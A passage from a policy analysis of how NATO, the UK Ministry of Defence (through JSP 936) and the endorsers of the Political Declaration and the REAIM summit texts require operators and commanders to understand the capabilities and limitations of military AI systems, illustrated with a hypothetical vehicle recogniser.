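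The Board planned a "process standard". Assessors applying such a standard usually check how a team worked, for example whether it recorded where its training images came from, rather than how often the recogniser is right. This suits NATO, whose AI ranges from office software to weapons, because no single error rate would fit all of it. But a commander given a certificate, like one given a completed Defense Innovation Unit worksheet, would still have to ask what failures the team had found.

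The leaders of NATO's own AI projects must also periodically assess whether they are following the principles. As worded, this duty would cover command software that NATO buys for its headquarters. A project's leader has a reason to rate it generously, and the founding summary doesn't mention that these self-assessments are independently checked or published. An outsider therefore can't learn from them whether the officers at a headquarters know when their software is likely to be wrong.

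NATO Allied Command Transformation reported in *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) that work on the standard began on 7 February 2023 and that the Board was due to finish it by the end of that year. The Board missed that deadline. Slides from NATO headquarters dated May 2024, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), restated the Board's aims without listing a finished standard, and the UK Ministry of Defence wrote in November 2024 that the Board was still developing one. It is unclear whether the Board has issued the standard since, so an AI system in NATO service in 2026 may not have a certificate.

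The Board also has instructions not to raise "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance". Any standard strict enough to reject a system is a barrier, and members could easily disagree about which barriers are necessary. This may have slowed the work, though that is a guess.

### The 2024 strategy and the autonomy plan

NATO revised its AI strategy in 2024, mainly to speed up adoption. The new text says it is vital to use technologies such as generative AI, where applicable, "as soon as possible". It keeps the six principles and adds plans for assessment templates, review processes and an alliance-wide testing network. The network would draw on test centres linked to NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups.

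The strategy says NATO needs to better understand which testing services, skilled testers and certification bodies exist, and how mature they are, before it can recommend good practice. NATO had adopted a principle that depends on verification three years earlier.

Under the strategy, test centres should be able to determine whether an AI application can be used safely and in line with the principles, under various "technological, procedural and operational conditions". This allows for trials in which real crews use the recogniser and testers count how many of its errors the crews accept. But the strategy doesn't call for such trials, and a centre that tested only the software could reasonably think it had done its job. The strategy also calls for an "AI ready" workforce but doesn't set out what users should know about a system's failures.

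NATO had already extended the principles to autonomous systems in a plan that Nguyen's slides date to 2022. NATO's summary applies all six principles to autonomous systems that use AI, such as the drone that strikes whatever its recogniser flags, and gives the Review Board some of the work of implementing them. The summary has no equivalent of the senior review or the training for operators and commanders that the US Directive requires.

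The plan aims for "appropriate levels of trust" in these systems. This is better than simply aiming to raise trust, but the summary gives no way to measure whether trust is appropriate. Nguyen listed AI's being "still a black box" among the main challenges, saying that this affects the trust of decision-makers, users and the public.

### The UK's "Understanding" principle

The United Kingdom shows how much a NATO member can do with its own rules. It has a principle called "Understanding", has published a detailed rulebook and has reported on its progress. This openness makes it a good example to study, though probably not a typical ally.

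Under the principle the UK published in June 2022, AI systems and their outputs "must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals", and a system's design must include ways to make this possible. Unlike NATO's clause, the UK's requires somebody to actually understand the system. "Relevant individuals" is as vague as the US phrase "relevant personnel", but the UK principle also covers outputs, which the US principle doesn't mention.

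*Understanding for AI in UK Defence*, an online training aid for project teams, reproduces the ministry's explanation of the principle. Depending on their role, people may need to know when a system should not be used and how it might fail. The ministry must also be able to audit its systems or their outputs well enough to satisfy whoever is formally accountable for them. This requirement is sensible if that person knows what to ask, but a poor audit could also meet it if the person is busy and easily satisfied.

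The UK Ministry of Defence's rulebook is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). The ministry had issued it internally by May 2024, according to its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), and published the main part that November as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It applies to all ministry staff, including users of any rank, in every phase of a system's life, so it covers both the captain who sends out the recogniser and the general above. Suppliers must meet its standards under their contracts.

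JSP 936 covers software that recognises objects in surveillance images, tools that advise on decisions, and language models used in personnel work. It leaves out public search engines and ordinary office tools where the risk is low. It uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended good practice.

Teams with older systems need to comply with the compulsory parts only as far as they can, and a team that can't meet a requirement may depart from it if the team assesses and manages the extra risk. The ministry's cover note describes the publication as "in many ways" a goal to work towards, because many supporting tools were unfinished. A review was due within two years, by November 2026.

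### How JSP 936 defines sufficient understanding

People need a level of understanding that is "sufficient for their responsible development and use" of a system. To find that level, a team must identify each group that deals with the system and analyse what the group does with it. This adds a procedure to the purpose reading. The definition is still somewhat circular, as paragraph G is, but the team has to work out an answer for each group, which an auditor can ask to see.

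The publication's examples of these groups include designers, operators, regulators, civilians and allied forces. The list doesn't name commanders, but it isn't exhaustive, and the passage on training covers people who decide whether to use a system.

The UK Ministry of Defence rejects the strong reading. It accepts that explaining an individual decision in human terms can be difficult or impossible, but argues that a system's "effectiveness and performance" are what matter. Testing can show how risky the system is overall, and people can judge from that whether to use it.

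That position is reasonable for most uses of the recogniser, but it does not fit well with a principle that requires people to understand outputs. JSP 936 partly addresses this problem by recommending that models provide appropriate explanations and measures of uncertainty.

### The evidence a project has to produce

The table shows the main requirements that affect what people can know about a system. The examples are invented.

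| Requirement | Must or should | Example for the recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Work out what each group needs to understand | Must | The captain needs the share of alerts that are right |
| Define the operating conditions and tell operators and risk owners | Must | Desert roads, dry daylight |
| Test realistic edge cases, and show safe behaviour outside the intended conditions | Must | Tractors; snow |
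| Supply information that lets people weigh the model's risks | Must, and it should include known errors | A sheet that lists tractors |
| Test old and new behaviour after an update | Must | Does version 1.4 still find lorries? |
| Monitor performance and surroundings in use | Must | A warning at the first snowfall |
| Explain outputs and show uncertainty | Should | An outline around the trailer |
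| Consider users' need to learn limits and calibrate trust | Should | Practice on false alarms |
| Identify other sources when AI gives advice | Should | A patrol report |

Telling operators about the intended conditions is compulsory, and it would have helped with the snow problem that the US Directive leaves partly open. But the provisions that would do most to stop a person accepting a wrong alert are mostly recommendations. Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its performance in the current conditions justifies, which is close to the opposite of automation bias. JSP 936 calls it "essential" that training covers cases that strain the human-machine team, though it doesn't mark this as a "must".

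One compulsory rule on training requires the ministry to give all staff suitable training and supervision until they are competent. In November 2024, however, the ministry had no set competency profiles for roles specific to AI, so each organisation had to decide what a competent operator of the recogniser would know.

JSP 936 also uses "traceability" differently from both the US and NATO clauses. In ordinary software, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that meets it, and back again. The ministry concedes that machine learning often makes this impossible at the most detailed level. Nobody can point to the lines of code that recognise a lorry, so the team must show that the training algorithm and the requirements for its data together meet the intent. An auditor would check, for example, that the training set contains pictures of lorries.

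When AI replaces people or older equipment, a team may be able to argue that its performance is "Globally At Least Equivalent" to what it replaces. This is a fair test of whether to buy the system, but it could mislead the people who use it. Suppose soldiers with binoculars misidentified 5 per cent of civilian vehicles, with no particular pattern, and the AI recogniser that replaces them also misidentifies 5 per cent, nearly all of them tractors. The overall error rate is the same, but a farmer on a tractor is in far more danger than before. A commander told only that the machine is "as good as the old method" has no reason to suspect this.

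### How a human check can lower the risk rating

Each use of AI is rated for ethical risk, and the rating determines who must approve it. Critical-risk uses need approval from the ministry's second permanent under secretary, one of its most senior officials, or, in exceptional cases, from ministers. The organisation concerned can approve lower-risk uses itself. AI used for "kinetic effects", meaning physical force such as strikes, merits special attention.

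The ministry bases approval on residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place "and working as intended". For a semi-autonomous weapon, a team can get a lower risk rating by listing "an operator checks every alert" as a safeguard. If the operator accepts 15 of every 20 wrong recommendations, like the first operator in the earlier example, the safeguard isn't working as intended, and the project has gone to a more junior official than it should have. The assessment would reveal this only if, before the rating was set, somebody had measured how well operators reject errors.

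Outsiders can't check the detailed criteria for the rating because they are in Part 2, which is not available to the general public, according to a page on *JSP 936* from the same training site.

### What the UK has reported

Every main organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence must send the second permanent under secretary an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. The ministry published a summary of the first statements, *Laying the Groundwork*, in October 2025. By then, seventeen organisations had nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. They included the three armed services, the defence science laboratory and the company that makes nuclear warheads.

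The ministry said its implementation was "at a formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and several were distributing material tailored to their own work. According to most of the statements, the wider workforce needed basic competence to use AI tools responsibly. The biggest difficulty across all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people, who would design the courses and check the evidence.

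This comes fairly close to a state reporting how it trains users, but it falls some way short of what paragraph G of the Declaration concerns, because a course on AI ethics needn't cover how a particular recogniser fails. The summary includes no test results and no figure for how many operators or commanders were trained on the systems they use. The senior officers don't fill the gap either, because their job is to make sure their organisation has people and procedures for assuring individual systems, not to assure those systems themselves.

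The ministry also judged that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity. It may be right, but it was assessing itself, and it published its summary without the evidence a reader would need to check. Its admissions about staff and skills deserve more weight than this judgment, as did the admissions in GAO's survey.

There is some evidence that the principle has changed how suppliers work. Kainos, a software company that applied the UK principles with the ministry's science laboratory, reports that "Understanding" led teams to discuss the risk of opacity in workshops. The teams then wrote model cards, explanations of their data and "trust statements". This is the supplier's own account of its good practice, and it doesn't show whether any user read the documents.

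### The Declaration's endorsers and the United States

Under paragraph G of the Declaration, endorsing states should do much of what JSP 936 sets out for British forces. The State Department counted 47 endorsing states in late 2023, so the total may have changed. China had not endorsed the Declaration, as the South China Morning Post noted at the time, but several countries with strong AI industries had, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

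The Declaration doesn't create a body to collect the information these states have promised to release, set a deadline for releasing it, or provide for anyone to check it. A state could meet the commitment with a paragraph on a ministry's website, and a state that published nothing could say that no information was appropriate to release.

The United States, the Declaration's sponsor, has also become less active in supporting it. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) records that the United States voted against two UN General Assembly resolutions in December 2025. The resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 164 votes to 6, and the United States had supported its predecessor a year earlier. The resolution on military AI passed by 167 to 5, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voting against it. The main practical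 step in the military AI resolution was to arrange three days of informal talks in Geneva.

Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration probably helps explain the American shift on autonomous weapons, along with geopolitical tension and objections to the text. The votes didn't end the US endorsement of the Declaration, and the Directive still requires training for operators and commanders. The United States could therefore keep following much of paragraph G for its own weapons while losing interest in persuading other states to do the same. It wouldn't need to announce this, because a government can stop promoting a non-binding text without withdrawing from it.

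### The summit texts of 2024 and 2026

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, produce their own documents. The United States presented its draft of the Declaration at the first summit, but the Declaration is separate from those documents. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, compares support for these texts.

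| Summit | Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 by July 2026 | No | No |

The list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) includes 24 of NATO's 32 members. The missing allies are the United States, Poland, Slovakia, the three Baltic states, Montenegro and North Macedonia. All of them except the United States and Montenegro were among the main co-sponsors of the UN resolution on military AI two months earlier, so absence from the list does not imply hostility to the subject.

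Paragraph 13 of REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026) closely resembles paragraph G. It recommends that operators "and those in the chain of command" receive training so that they understand a system's capabilities and limitations, but it omits paragraph G's qualifier "sufficiently". The chain of command is also a wider group than the people who approve a system's use, so a general who never authorises a particular flight would need some training too.

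The paragraph adds a structured phase of training and familiarisation before operational use. This is useful because an inspector can check whether the phase took place. A unit that received the recogniser on Monday and used it on the southern road on Tuesday would have missed it, even if its soldiers said they understood the system. The paragraph also recommends involving relevant personnel in development and testing, where an operator might mention the tractors before an engineer had thought of them. It doesn't repeat the Declaration's aim of reducing automation bias.

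The sentence before it lists the factors that determine how much human involvement is appropriate. Several, such as the system's function and the operational context, resemble those in the American list of 2016, but training and fatigue are additions. They matter because a display that is safe with a rested, practised crew can be dangerous with an exhausted one. The sentence doesn't specify whether these factors call for more or less human involvement. A tired operator might be a reason to bring in a second person or, on a less cautious view, to leave more to the machine.

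All this is advice to governments, and fewer of them endorsed it than had endorsed the vaguer texts. According to The Sun Malaysia, Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research confirmed that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. There may be other reasons. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes delegates who blamed tension between the United States and Europe, and RSIS thinks the summit lost momentum when it was postponed from 2025. If the discomfort Afina described was a major reason, each attempt to spell out "sufficient understanding" may reduce the number of states that sign.

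### Do non-binding texts spread common practice?

Supporters of such texts can point to similarities. The US principle of 2020 and the UK principle of 2022 both use the words "appropriate" and "relevant", and paragraph G's "capabilities and limitations" reappears in the summit text of 2026. Bruun and colleagues report that states listed explainability, understandability and traceability among the safeguards they wanted in their 2025 submissions to the UN secretary-general. States would have taken much longer to agree on a treaty, if they had agreed on one at all.

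Some of the sharing went beyond vocabulary. The UK ministry describes its principles as closely aligned with NATO's and plans to use the Review Board's results in later versions of JSP 936. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon under President Biden was developing guides to responsible AI and had published or was preparing versions for foreign allies. An ally with a small defence ministry could save a lot of work by borrowing a larger ministry's list of questions.

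It is harder to show that the texts caused the practice. The UK adopted its principle eight months before the first draft of the Declaration, so the Declaration can't be the reason for it. Many of the rules in JSP 936 build on older British standards for safety and software, and the ministry might well have written something similar without any international text. The Declaration's influence would be easiest to see in a state that, unlike the UK, had no such standards when it endorsed the Declaration.

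States can also follow the same wording in very different ways. One endorsing state might spend two days showing operators the recogniser's false alarms, while another might show them a slide that says "AI has limitations". Both could truthfully say that they train people in capabilities and limitations. Few states have described their views in any detail. Only 31 UN members answered the secretary-general's request on military AI, so at least 16 of the Declaration's 47 early endorsers sent nothing of their own.

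Secrecy explains some of the silence. The A Coruña text encourages states to share information about national oversight only "where consistent with national security", and a state that published its recogniser's error rates in snow would help anyone trying to hide a lorry from it. But the UK has published most of its rules, and an account of its staff shortages, without apparent harm. A state could also publish how many hours its operators train on a system, or whether they have to pass a test on its failures, without revealing the failures themselves.

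The UK requires more than an ally's stated principles before it uses that ally's AI. Under JSP 936, the responsible senior officer must be satisfied that AI from another country meets UK policy before British forces use it, which includes obtaining a statement of ethical assurance. The ministry notes that partners may have developed their AI in ways incompatible with that policy. An ally that wanted British troops to use its recogniser would therefore have to show what it had tested and what it had found. This requirement gives the ally's engineers a more immediate reason to record the problem with tractors than their government's endorsement of the Declaration does.
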